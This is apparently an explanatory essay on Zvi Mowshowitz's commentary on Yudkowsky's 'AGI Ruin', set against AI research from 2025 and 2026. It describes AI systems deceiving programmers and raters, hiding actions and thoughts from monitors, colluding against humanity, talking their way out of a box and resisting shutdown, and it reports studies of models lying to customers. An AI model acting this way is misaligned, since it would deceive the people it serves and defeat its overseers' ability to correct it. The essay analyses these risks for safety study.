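# Zvi Mowshowitz's point-by-point commentary on Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities"

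## Yudkowsky's list and Mowshowitz's summary of it in ten claims

*AGI Ruin* (2022), subtitled "A List of Lethalities", is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI. He published it on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means a system that can learn and do at least the range of intellectual work that humans do. Eight days after the essay appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered it point by point in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepted most of the list, but his main doubt was about a claim that much of the argument depends on.

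### The list

Yudkowsky began by apologising for the list's form. He had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed, partly because readers have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and some get angry if their own objection is not addressed first. So he published a "poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than nothing.

Three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1, come before point 1. In point −3 Yudkowsky assumes that the reader already accepts the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. An extremely capable system can pursue almost any goal, even a pointless one, so more intelligence doesn't guarantee kinder goals. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. For example, a machine that fetches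 coffee and a machine that proves theorems both do better if nobody switches them off, and both can use more money and more computers. Either machine could therefore be dangerous to people without hating them. Mowshowitz accepts both ideas in one line. He later says that an AGI able to kill everyone would by default do so, because that makes its goals easier to reach, whatever they are.

Alignment ordinarily means making an AI pursue what its makers intend. In point −2, Yudkowsky says he would settle for far less. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This answers the objection that he is demanding perfection or a mathematical proof of safety.

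Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He writes in point −1 that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) in six months. He draws a comparison with neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. For decades, most researchers put a fragile function, the sigmoid, inside each artificial neuron. Then they switched to the ReLU, which returns either its input or zero, whichever is larger, and works much better. This simple solution had been available all along, but nobody knew it. Yudkowsky expects the first builders of AGI to be working with the equivalent of sigmoids.

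The 43 points fall into three parts. Points 1 to 9 describe the strategic situation. Yudkowsky argues that AGI would not stop at human ability, and that a sufficiently capable one could defeat humanity through something as ordinary as an internet connection. Its builders therefore face a *first critical try*, the first time an AI runs at a level of ability where a failure of alignment would kill everyone. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from that failure. Holding back does not save them, because other groups will soon be able to build the same thing. Someone therefore has to perform a *pivotal act*, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate how much power such an act would take. He holds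 that there is no *weak pivotal act*, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out.

Points 10 to 36 cover the technical difficulties of alignment, in four groups:

- **Points 10 to 15** concern the jump from training to use. Developers can only train an AI safely while it is weak, and must then hope that its good behaviour survives under very different conditions, at a level of ability where mistakes are fatal.
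- **Points 16 to 24** concern what training puts into a system. Training works by gradient descent: it changes the network's numbers a little at a time to improve a score, the loss function. The score may fail to capture what the makers want (a failure of outer alignment), or a system that scores well may be pursuing something else (a failure of inner alignment). Yudkowsky's evidence for the inner failure is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors strictly for reproduction, and their descendants invented contraception.
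- **Points 25 to 33** concern *interpretability*, research that reads what a neural network is computing from its internal workings, and the related hope that people could check an AI's outputs before acting on them.
- **Points 34 to 36** reject some remaining schemes, such as playing several AIs off against each other or keeping an AI in a sealed "box".

In point 24, Yudkowsky describes two approaches to building a safe AGI and says neither will work. One is to give the AI humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He considers this far too complicated to get right on the first try. The other is *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The obstacle here is again instrumental convergence, since an AI can't achieve its goal if it is shut down.

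Points 37 to 43 concern the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky argues that most AI safety researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, that more money would mostly produce research of little value, and that there is no plan. He considers it a bad sign in itself that he was still the one writing the list twenty-one years after he entered the field.

Other readers shared his opinion of its organisation. One of them wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* to shorten the points and rearrange them under new headings. A commenter there wanted the passage on pivotal acts removed because it was unsuitable for technology executives and military officers. The summary's author kept the idea but removed the mention of burning GPUs. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists ten simpler points for readers who need the basics more than the open technical problems. The original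 stayed in circulation, and AI Safety Fundamentals includes its own recording of it, *AGI Ruin*, among its course resources.

### The commentary and its author

Mowshowitz came to the subject from games and business. *A kind of 'Magic'* (Hackett and Roberts, 2020), a profile in *Fortune*, described him as a champion of Magic: The Gathering, a fantasy card game in which players build their own decks, with a knack for beating expensive decks with cheap cards. He had also worked in the Las Vegas gambling industry and at the trading firm Jane Street, and had run MetaMed, a short-lived medical research start-up. At the time, he was developing an online card game. He now writes mainly about AI on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

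Mowshowitz opens the commentary by warning that he does not work in AI safety, lacks technical knowledge of the field and expects to be wrong in many ways. He had not intended to write it, for fear of wasting people's time and making stupid errors. But many people thought his response would be valuable, and anonymous sponsors paid for his time, which he took as further evidence that the post was worth writing. He does not name the sponsors or the sum. His warning matters more for some of his verdicts than for others. He argues from experience about competition between groups and how institutions fail, but he says he relies largely on conversations with people who do the work for his view of what researchers can see inside a neural network.

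The commentary begins with its conclusions, because Mowshowitz wanted people to read them, and then gives a verdict on each point of the list in order. Some verdicts are only two words, such as the "Yes, obviously" he gives points 1 and 2. Under point 37, on whether newcomers or veterans solve hard problems, he writes a short essay about his experience with start-ups and Magic. He recalls that as a veteran player he became much better at getting things right on the first try but worse at real innovation.

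Besides giving a verdict on each of the 43 points, Mowshowitz tried to reconstruct the single consistent model in Yudkowsky's head that he believed they all came from. He thought a good summary would describe that model and not just shorten the points, and he wrote that if he had the model wrong, that would be important to clarify. He left out the question of when AGI will arrive and assumed that some group will one day be able to build it. As he reads the list, the timing that matters is the "endgame", which starts once the first team can build an AGI capable of destroying the world.

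### Whether the ranting is evidence

The list is angry, repetitive, and often contemptuous of other researchers. Mowshowitz thought a calmer version would have been a worse guide to what Yudkowsky believes. He had made the same case about an earlier post, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, December 2021), which attacked attempts to predict the date of AGI by comparing computers with the brain or with evolution. A reader, Aryeh Englander, commented that the condescending style made the post hard to get through and its ideas hard to take seriously. Mowshowitz replied that the condescension was "important information". He argued that Yudkowsky had never found a short way to convey his central idea, so readers had to work it out from many examples of his thinking, and that hiding his attitude would make this harder.

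Mowshowitz quotes that reply in his commentary. He thinks the tone still helps a reader build an "Inner Eliezer", a mental copy good enough to predict what Yudkowsky would think of a new proposal. But he also treats the tone as evidence about the world. Yudkowsky wrote a rant because nobody else had produced the better document, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that humanity is failing to look at the problem.

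A commenter on LessWrong objected that this is extremely weak evidence, because people rant all the time, even when they are wrong. In the commenter's view, a rant should raise a reader's estimate of the danger only if the reader already agrees with the person ranting. The objection succeeds against the claim about the world, since an author who was badly mistaken about AGI and frustrated that nobody listened would have written in much the same tone. It is weaker against the claim about Yudkowsky, because how a person argues reveals something about how that person thinks.

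Even there, the information can count against him. Englander, trying to explain the bad reaction to the earlier post, described a half-formed inference that a reader may draw when a writer accuses many careful people of stupid mistakes. The reader may think it more likely that the writer has misrepresented them. Englander did not endorse this inference, but other readers will make it. Mowshowitz seems to have seen the problem, because he also wanted someone else to write a second version that was properly organised and left out the ranting.

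### The ten claims

Mowshowitz reduced the list to ten claims, which he numbered M1 to M10. Where he says he fully agrees, he means "for all practical purposes".

| Claim | What it asserts | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone, and there is no second chance. | Full agreement |
| M2 | Every known pivotal act needs a powerful AGI; weak systems are not enough. | Mostly agrees; hopes for a path nobody has found yet |
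| M3 | Unless a pivotal act stops it, AGI arrives more or less on schedule, safe or not. Within two years of the first group's being able to build an unsafe one, five more groups can. | Least convinced |
| M4 | Powerful AGI is so different that safety methods for weak AGI will fail on it. | Full agreement |
| M5 | Most safety ideas and most safety work are useless for making a powerful AGI safe. | Full agreement |
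| M6 | Nobody has a useful plan. Only Yudkowsky seems to understand the problems well enough to explain them, and people who cannot explain them cannot do useful work. | Mostly agrees; less sure that there are no valuable others |
| M7 | Most attempts at AI safety turn into capabilities work, and the whole effort has so far done more harm than good. | Full agreement |
| M8 | Nobody knows what is going on inside these systems, and any such knowledge would break down once developers used it in training. | Mostly agrees; feels unable to judge how far interpretability will get |
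| M9 | The problem would be solvable with enough time and survivable failures. We get neither, and an attempt too weak to kill anyone does not show whether a solution works. | Full agreement |
| M10 | Therefore, doom. | Follows from M1 to M9 |

On M10, Mowshowitz grants that doom follows if the other nine claims are true. He doubts some of the nine, so this does not commit him to expecting doom. He also holds that the probability of doom is unacceptably high even if all his optimistic doubts turn out to be right, though he gives no figure. He adds that these doubts mostly do not change what needs doing or show anyone how to do it.

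M7 differs from the other claims because Yudkowsky does not state it in the list. In point 38 he complains that the safety field is unproductive and that a billion dollars more would mostly produce noise. Mowshowitz infers a more serious charge than waste, that safety researchers are speeding up the danger by doing capabilities work, which makes AI more able rather than safer. He marks M7 as "not explicitly said" but centrally important. Because M7 is his own inference, his full agreement with it cannot count as a second opinion on something Yudkowsky had argued.

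Mowshowitz's views on M3 and M9 are also in some tension. He accepts M9 in full, including the statement that we will not get enough time, but the shortage of time comes mainly from M3, the claim he believes least. He may have meant only that nobody can count on having enough time, since he says that people probably cannot know how much they have. The difference matters to the conclusion because, by his account, having to succeed on the first try makes alignment very hard but perhaps still solvable, while also having to do it quickly makes it all but impossible.

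## The two-year deadline and the need for one decisive act

Mowshowitz doubts two of Yudkowsky's first nine points: the deadline in point 4 and the claim in point 7 that no weak pivotal act exists.

### The points he accepts

In point 1 Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero to support his view of AGI's potential. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. In point 2 he describes how an AGI could use an internet connection as a weapon. It could email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pay or persuade someone to mix the proteins into a first microscopic factory. Mowshowitz tells readers who dislike this example to ignore it, because a sufficiently intelligent system that can talk to people "simply wins". He also accepts point 3, that alignment must work on the first critical try, though he allows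 a very small chance of a second try.

In points 5 and 6, Yudkowsky explains why caution by one developer isn't enough. He writes that a sponge is safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. In point 8, he adds that developers cannot confine an ability to approved uses, since any method that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one. Mowshowitz agrees with all three points. He amends point 9, where Yudkowsky compares an AI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents it. Mowshowitz thinks the danger comes from the people and the AI together, so people could conceivably do the dangerous part of the thinking themselves.

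### The doubt about the deadline

According to point 4, five other actors will catch up with the leading one within two years. Yudkowsky reasons that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI. If all powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would only delay the deadline. To remove it, the whole world would have to stop progress in hardware and software.

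Mowshowitz replies in *On AGI Ruin*, "This is NOT obvious to me." He thinks the prediction assumes, without saying so, that AGI needs no further deep insight, that several groups will each have the insight, or that the first group will leak it in a form that others can use. He admits that this sometimes happens, and several groups had just learned to generate images from text at about the same time. But he also knows of discoveries that nobody made for years although anyone could have, and of inventors who told everyone about their invention and were ignored. His doubt is related to point 22, on whether general intelligence has a simple core.

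Point 4 also assumes that the sixth-best group is less than two years behind the best. Mowshowitz sees no reason to be confident of that. A leading team may have practical skills it cannot write down, more money, or a willingness to work at a scale others won't attempt.

Mowshowitz gathers from Yudkowsky's other writings that Yudkowsky expects thieves to steal the code and remove its safeguards. Mowshowitz agrees that security will matter and may be expensive. But the thieves would have to know what to steal and be able to run it, and he writes that he is "done assuming such competencies will exist at all".

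A commenter on LessWrong answered that the thief to worry about was China. Keeping code from China would mean never connecting it to the internet, even to update a software package. The developer would need its own building without wireless networks, trustworthy guards, and cleaners who never came near a computer. Even then, the commenter thought, the code might stay secret for only a few years. The reply shows convincingly that theft is hard to prevent, but it does not address Mowshowitz's other question, whether the thieves could use what they took. A few years of secrecy would also be longer than the deadline in point 4, if a developer could keep up such precautions.

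Mowshowitz still thinks waiting is dangerous, because a group that holds back always runs some risk that another group is closer than it expects, and it faces pressure from its own members to go ahead. He says the two-year scenario is not all that unlikely.

### How much the deadline matters

A calculation shows what his doubt does to the overall risk. The numbers here are invented for illustration; Mowshowitz gives none. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the deadline holds. Suppose also that the chance of ruin is 95% if it holds and 50% if it does not. The total is then

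0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77, or 77%.

Someone certain of the deadline would say 95%, so the doubt reduces the estimate by 18 percentage points, to 77%. Even a 20% chance of the deadline gives 59%. Under these assumptions the estimate can't fall below 50%, the risk when there is plenty of time. To justify a much lower estimate, a reader has to argue that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks. This is why Mowshowitz can reject the deadline as unproven and still find the situation unacceptable.

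### How fast rivals caught up in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, offer one test. OpenAI released the first well-known one, a preview of o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, and reported that it performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. By the end of February, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba had also released reasoning models. Five companies had therefore followed OpenAI within six months, though their models were not all equally good.

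In a more recent case, from mathematics, Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns the limits of algebraic computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought that the two proofs used similar techniques. So at least two developers were level in a field where insight matters a great deal. Yudkowsky expects this pattern, but two leaders being level is weaker evidence for it than five followers catching up.

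Hacking is closer to the kind of ability point 4 is about. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. On exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

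Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, but its lead over its nearest rival, GPT-5.5, was worth about four months of ordinary progress, and the two intervals overlap. Other companies were further behind. On a test that required attacks to be completed from start to finish, Epoch AI lists a success rate of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 0% for both Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz's summary of point 4 had named Facebook, which Meta owns, among the five groups that would catch up within two years. Meta was clearly behind the leader on this test, but the result cannot show whether it would need more than two years to catch up.

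The size of the lead also depended on the ability. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at *finding* flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This fits Mowshowitz's 2022 remark that the advantage that counts is one "in the place that turns out to matter", though nobody knows yet which ability that will be.

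Opinions differ on how far behind the followers are. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) argued that progress in downloadable models had made restricting Mythos pointless. In his reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed that anyone could keep such hacking ability out of the wrong hands. Mowshowitz seems to see a wider gap. In his weekly newsletter *AI #197* (December 2026), he wrote that new AI abilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. His wording implies that they do have one.

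A lead of a few months may also matter more than its length suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder, in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that pace. At the 4.7-month rate, a developer seven months behind has a little over a third of the leader's ability by the institute's measure. Yudkowsky's deadline is given in years, but what a leader can do with its lead also depends on this gap in ability.

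The record supports Yudkowsky more than Mowshowitz on timing. Rivals often needed only months to match a new ability they could see, so two years now looks like a high estimate. This evidence is indirect, though, because point 4 concerns the ability to destroy the world, and nobody has shown an AI with that ability. Rivals also knew that o1 worked and could study its answers. A company that kept its system secret would leave rivals with much less to study, and if that system could do AI research, a lead of months might grow before anyone noticed. Mowshowitz's doubt is still reasonable for a hidden breakthrough, which is the case he had in mind.

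### Whether a weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky argues in point 7 that, if the deadline does hold, no one could meet it with an AI that is safe merely because it is weak. Stopping every other AGI project takes a lot of power, because the other actors do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the person trying to stop them. An AI that could help would therefore have to do things people could not work out for themselves, which would make it too capable to be safe in that way. Setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply well-sourced arguments would be "cool", he says, but would not stop Facebook.

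In point 11, Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't learn the decisive act by practising it. Developers can run a safe, cheap exercise millions of times, but they can't let an AI fail a thousand times at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. The AI must therefore succeed at a task far from anything it practised, and its good behaviour must carry over to that task too.

Mowshowitz is less sure, and gives three reasons in *On AGI Ruin*. People might manage some pivotal act by themselves, since human thinking is "not exactly safe" either. If he had an idea he thought would work, he would not publish it, and it would certainly be outside what the public considers acceptable. He also thinks many failed searches are surprisingly weak evidence, because the searchers share blind spots.

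The argument in point 7 counts against the first reason. If people could stop all AGI projects without AI, they could do it now, against opponents as capable as themselves. Mowshowitz doesn't explain how they would overcome those opponents.

The argument from secrecy is hard to test, because the public would hear of no workable act whether none exists or everyone who finds one keeps quiet. Mowshowitz is therefore right that this silence should not persuade anyone that the search is hopeless, but it doesn't support his hope either. No amount of failure could refute him, although one successful weak act would refute Yudkowsky.

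His point about blind spots is easier to test, because new people with different backgrounds could search. A commenter on LessWrong suggested a private essay contest in which entrants would send their ideas to a panel whose competence and discretion they trusted. The panel would publish harmless insights, return dangerous ones, and pass promising ones to people who could act on them. The contest would also weaken the excuse that people have good ideas but keep them secret. If many independent entrants could safely report their ideas and none had a good one, that would be stronger evidence than public silence that good ideas are lacking. The contest would still miss anyone who trusted no panel.

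### Checking what people could not have found

A weak pivotal act could also be a plan or design that a powerful AI writes and people use only after checking it. Yudkowsky rejects this in points 28 to 30 because the AI searches among options that people never consider, and its output affects a world that nobody fully understands. He argues that if people can foresee every effect of a plan, the AI that made it is much weaker than they are in that field. He adds that people couldn't be sure of foreseeing every effect even if the plan came from an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

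Mowshowitz thinks this combines two tasks of different difficulty. People can't review every possibility an AI considers, but they may be able to judge the one it proposes. In his example, an AI might be a vastly better mathematician than Terence Tao, one of the best in the world, and occasionally cheat on a step. Tao could still read the proof and tell whether it was right, because verifying a proof takes much less intelligence than finding it. Mowshowitz believes many practical problems are similar, including some dangerous ones, though he makes an exception for nanotechnology and protein folding. So he accepts that nobody has named a checkable output that would save the world, but he isn't convinced that none exists.

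He is very confident that an AGI much smarter than people could get its readers to do what it wants. If so, Tao can safely read proofs only from a system that is brilliant at mathematics but much less able in other ways.

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this kind of system. One proposed asking an AI for an alignment textbook as good as ten Terence Taos could write in twenty years, and having today's experts verify it. The commenter argued that humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would beat people at mathematics long before it could deceive them. Developers could also have the AI write several textbooks, resetting it each time so that it had no memory of the earlier ones, and compare the proofs.

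Others doubted that an AI could be clever enough to write the textbook and still be harmless. One replied that persuading people to let it out looks much easier than solving alignment. Another pointed out how easily people already fall for crude manipulation. A third argued that the design in the textbook would have to withstand attack, so the AI would have to be superhumanly good at thinking like an attacker, and would then be good at deception too. The first commenter answered that these skills don't always go together in humans, since some security researchers are poor at reading people.

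The most serious objection came from a commenter who wrote that most alignment work consists of working out what the problem is and finding a promising way to approach it, rather than proving things that are hard to prove. If so, Tao's ability to check proofs is of limited help.

Mathematics has since gone largely as Mowshowitz expected. On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that joins every point in a network. "Linear time" means that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means that the method makes no random choices. According to Aaronson, finding such an algorithm had been a huge open problem for decades, and his wife had spent about two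 years on it. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the argument and simplified it.

The same gap between checking and finding exists in the spanning tree problem. *Sensitivity Analysis of Minimum Spanning Trees in Sub-Inverse-Ackermann Time* (2014) cites several linear-time methods for checking whether a given spanning tree has the smallest total weight. At the time, the only known linear-time method for finding such a tree relied on random choices.

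Some proofs can now be checked without a mathematician like Terence Tao. Both proofs of Valiant's conjecture came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Aaronson considers this stricter than the usual standard for a journal. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, was first 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Anthropic had used its model Claude to cut it to 76,000. A computer could check the longer version even though nobody could read through it. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, and nobody knows how to write such a theorem for alignment.

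These successes show that experts can check an honest answer they did not find themselves, but that addresses only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Khanna and his colleagues had no reason to suspect that the model was trying to deceive them, and a correct algorithm for spanning trees has no hidden effects on the world.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI can judge safety research, comes closer to the textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The study estimated how often researchers would prefer the same proposal out of two. The figure was 53% before discussion, when chance would give 50%, and 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence. The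 final test used 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, on which the researchers agreed 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, so people could not just hand the checking to another AI.

Agreement between researchers wouldn't show that they were right, and no one has carried out the proposals to see which were better. Some of the disagreement arose only because a researcher had misread a proposal. A finished textbook would also give readers more to check than a proposal does, including results they could try to reproduce. Still, if experts barely agree at first about which safety experiment is more promising, they would struggle to approve a whole theory of alignment from an AI they had reason to distrust. Checking is easiest when people can say exactly what a correct answer is, which they cannot yet do for alignment.

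## Whether alignment is as hard as the list says, and whether the field can solve it

In the rest of the list, Yudkowsky explains why nobody yet knows how to align an AGI and why he doesn't expect the field to find out in time. Mowshowitz agrees with most of this. His doubts are about how much people can learn from weak systems, how well they will understand a network's inner workings, whether an AI might accept correction, and who is likely to solve the problem.

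### Ten points he simply accepts

Mowshowitz accepts Yudkowsky's points about the jump from training to use (points 10, 12 and 15) and inner alignment (16), and his rejection of schemes such as boxing (34 to 36). He also accepts that no score for alignment is reliable, because an AI can earn a high one by fooling the people who award it (18). Finally, he accepts Yudkowsky's warnings that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches an AI to hide them (27), and that an AI that understands its situation can choose what its makers see (31).

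This agreement adds no argument to Yudkowsky's, and it adds little authority because Mowshowitz disclaims technical knowledge. Point 15, which Yudkowsky supports with the example of human evolution, is a partial exception. Mowshowitz thinks it holds without the example, because some things that are true of a weak system will stop being true as it gets stronger, and its makers won't have realised they were relying on them.

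In point 34, Yudkowsky predicts that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Mowshowitz admits in *On AGI Ruin* that this point won't convince anyone who isn't already convinced. A commenter on LessWrong asked what had convinced him, since AIs that developed slowly under human laws might go on obeying them. Another commenter replied that such AIs might obey only while they were too weak to win. Once they were collectively stronger than humanity, they could negotiate new rules that left people out. This reply supplies the step missing from point 34, though it assumes that the AIs' goals conflict with human survival.

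### Deception in systems that are still safe

In point 13, Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear while AI is still safe to study. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, which he expects a superintelligence to do. Without further information, he guesses that this problem appears about as early as the typical one, so about half of the problems would first appear after it.

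Mowshowitz considers deception a basic ability, since humans, dogs and cats all deceive. He concludes that researchers should find it easy to produce in a safe system. He worries more about problems that appear in neither weak AIs nor people, because nobody can think of them in advance. Preparing for those would take a general solution.

Point 14 concerns an AI that sees a real chance to overthrow its makers. Mowshowitz expects early versions of this behavior too, since people seize control of their own rewards all the time. But if researchers only try to make a system stop, he thinks their fix has almost no chance of working in a dangerous system. He thinks trying to understand the cause might work slightly better.

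Deception did appear early. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the company owed the customer, and lies counted only if that answer was correct. The model then received private instructions that favoured the company but didn't mention lying. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases, and the average rate was about 24%. Without the incentive, the rate was at most 2.1% in the models for which the study reports it.

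These were lies to customers, not developers, but they show that models can knowingly say false things long before they are superintelligent. This weakens point 13 as an argument about timing. If deception is a typical problem and it has already appeared, many of the problems expected later may also appear while AI is still safe. But early deception also makes developers' work harder, because a model that can behave well just for a test may already have problems they can't see.

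Either way, a lot depends on whether fixes last. In the customer-service study, researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on its own conversations in which the customer got what the company owed. On new cases, its rate of lying fell from 51% to 40% (95% interval for the drop: 3 to 18 points). In another version of the training, a second model picked out conversations without lies. This did not clearly reduce lying, and in conversations without an incentive, the remaining lies succeeded 76% of the time, up from 41%. The same thing happened when the researchers trained the model on conversations *with* lies, so the aim of the training probably wasn't the cause.

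Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, achieved a larger reduction. Their model played someone persuading a buyer to view a house, and they measured how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and rewarded it for not misleading the buyer. Its deception score was 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the standard version's 0.49. But they trained and tested it on the same task, so the result doesn't show whether it would be as honest on another.

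Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to testing that. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small models. The best method for deception, developed on a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), also worked on one 4.5 times as large. However, Yudkowsky worries about a system that learns good behaviour while weak and then becomes much more capable. They applied the method to the larger model from scratch, and did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

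*DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models with and without inducements to deceive. Some that were honest under neutral conditions became much more deceptive under inducement, enough to reverse the models' rankings. This is a reason for caution even without any gain in ability. Mowshowitz was right that researchers could study deception early, and his pessimism about narrow fixes still looks reasonable.

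### An AI that tells people what they like

In point 20, Yudkowsky argues that people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns to please them learns the mistakes too. He writes that an AI that maximised the ratings perfectly would kill the people giving them.

Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. An AI that tells people what they want to hear will sometimes choose a wrong answer over a right one, but politicians do that too, and people often survive it. He thinks he or Yudkowsky could probably use such an AGI to carry out a pivotal act without killing a billion people, but only if the AI tries to please its raters one answer at a time and never plans ahead to win better ratings later. A commenter added that the comparison is too favorable to the AI, since politicians are slow and fairly predictable, voters can remove them, and they still kill a lot of people.

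A mild case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. People noticed the problem and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much as Mowshowitz's argument would suggest.

His condition is harder to meet now that developers train AI agents on long tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studied agents whose raters could not see everything they did. Training for success drove the rate of deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, because hidden actions helped the agents succeed and raters could not penalise them. The study's method reduced the rate to almost zero. In a role-playing task, the agent trained this way always confessed its errors, and the model standing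 in for human raters penalised that honesty with a low score, which is the kind of mistake point 20 describes.

The effect of feedback also depends on the task. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, often using human ratings. The smaller Llama model became 70% less deceptive in conversations about nutrition, but the larger one became 235% more deceptive in the house-viewing task. So training a model to please raters can make it more honest when the task rewards accuracy and less honest when the task rewards persuasion.

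Point 19 is a more general version of the problem. Developers can train an AI on its sensor data and reward signal, but they have no known way to make it care about the things in the world that those signals represent. In Yudkowsky's example, no image from a webcam can guarantee that the world outside the frame is safe. Mowshowitz suspects that some innovation could overcome this, but he has no proposal, and he considers it a bad sign that nobody else has managed it.

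### Whether alignment has a simple core

In point 21, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the score in every training case and differs from it elsewhere. He concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so in unfamiliar situations a system may stay competent but no longer pursue what its makers intended.

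Mowshowitz accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but doubts the argument for it, because wrong beliefs can also escape correction if they cause no errors during training, or only errors that do not affect the score. He reconstructs the argument as two claims. The first is that training for ability is more likely to produce a general solution than training for good behaviour. The second is that a system may settle on a slightly wrong goal and keep it while its abilities continue to improve. He finds both likely enough to plan for.

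In point 22, Yudkowsky gives a deeper reason. He thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find, and that alignment has no such core. Evolution produced people who can walk on the Moon but do not want as many descendants as possible.

According to *On AGI Ruin*, evolution had little reason to give animals an explicit wish for descendants. An animal that can't plan gains nothing from one, and a fixed goal might even have made it less adaptable. The wish would become useful only once people were clever enough to face many choices their instincts had not prepared them for. Mowshowitz thinks that may have been as late as industrial civilisation, which would have left natural selection very little time to act. A simple core of alignment could therefore exist even if evolution didn't find it.

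This answers the evidence from evolution well, but it raises a problem for AI. Mowshowitz says today's weak systems don't need the kind of alignment a powerful one would. If so, training them doesn't select for the core any more than evolution did, and someone would have to look for it deliberately.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that language models became more honest the longer they reasoned, which is some evidence for a natural tendency towards honesty. It proposes that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of a model's possible answers, so further reasoning tends to move the model away from a deceptive one. This tendency would help developers if it held generally, but these models learned from human writing, and it may not survive in a system with goals that deception would serve.

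### Corrigibility and fair procedures

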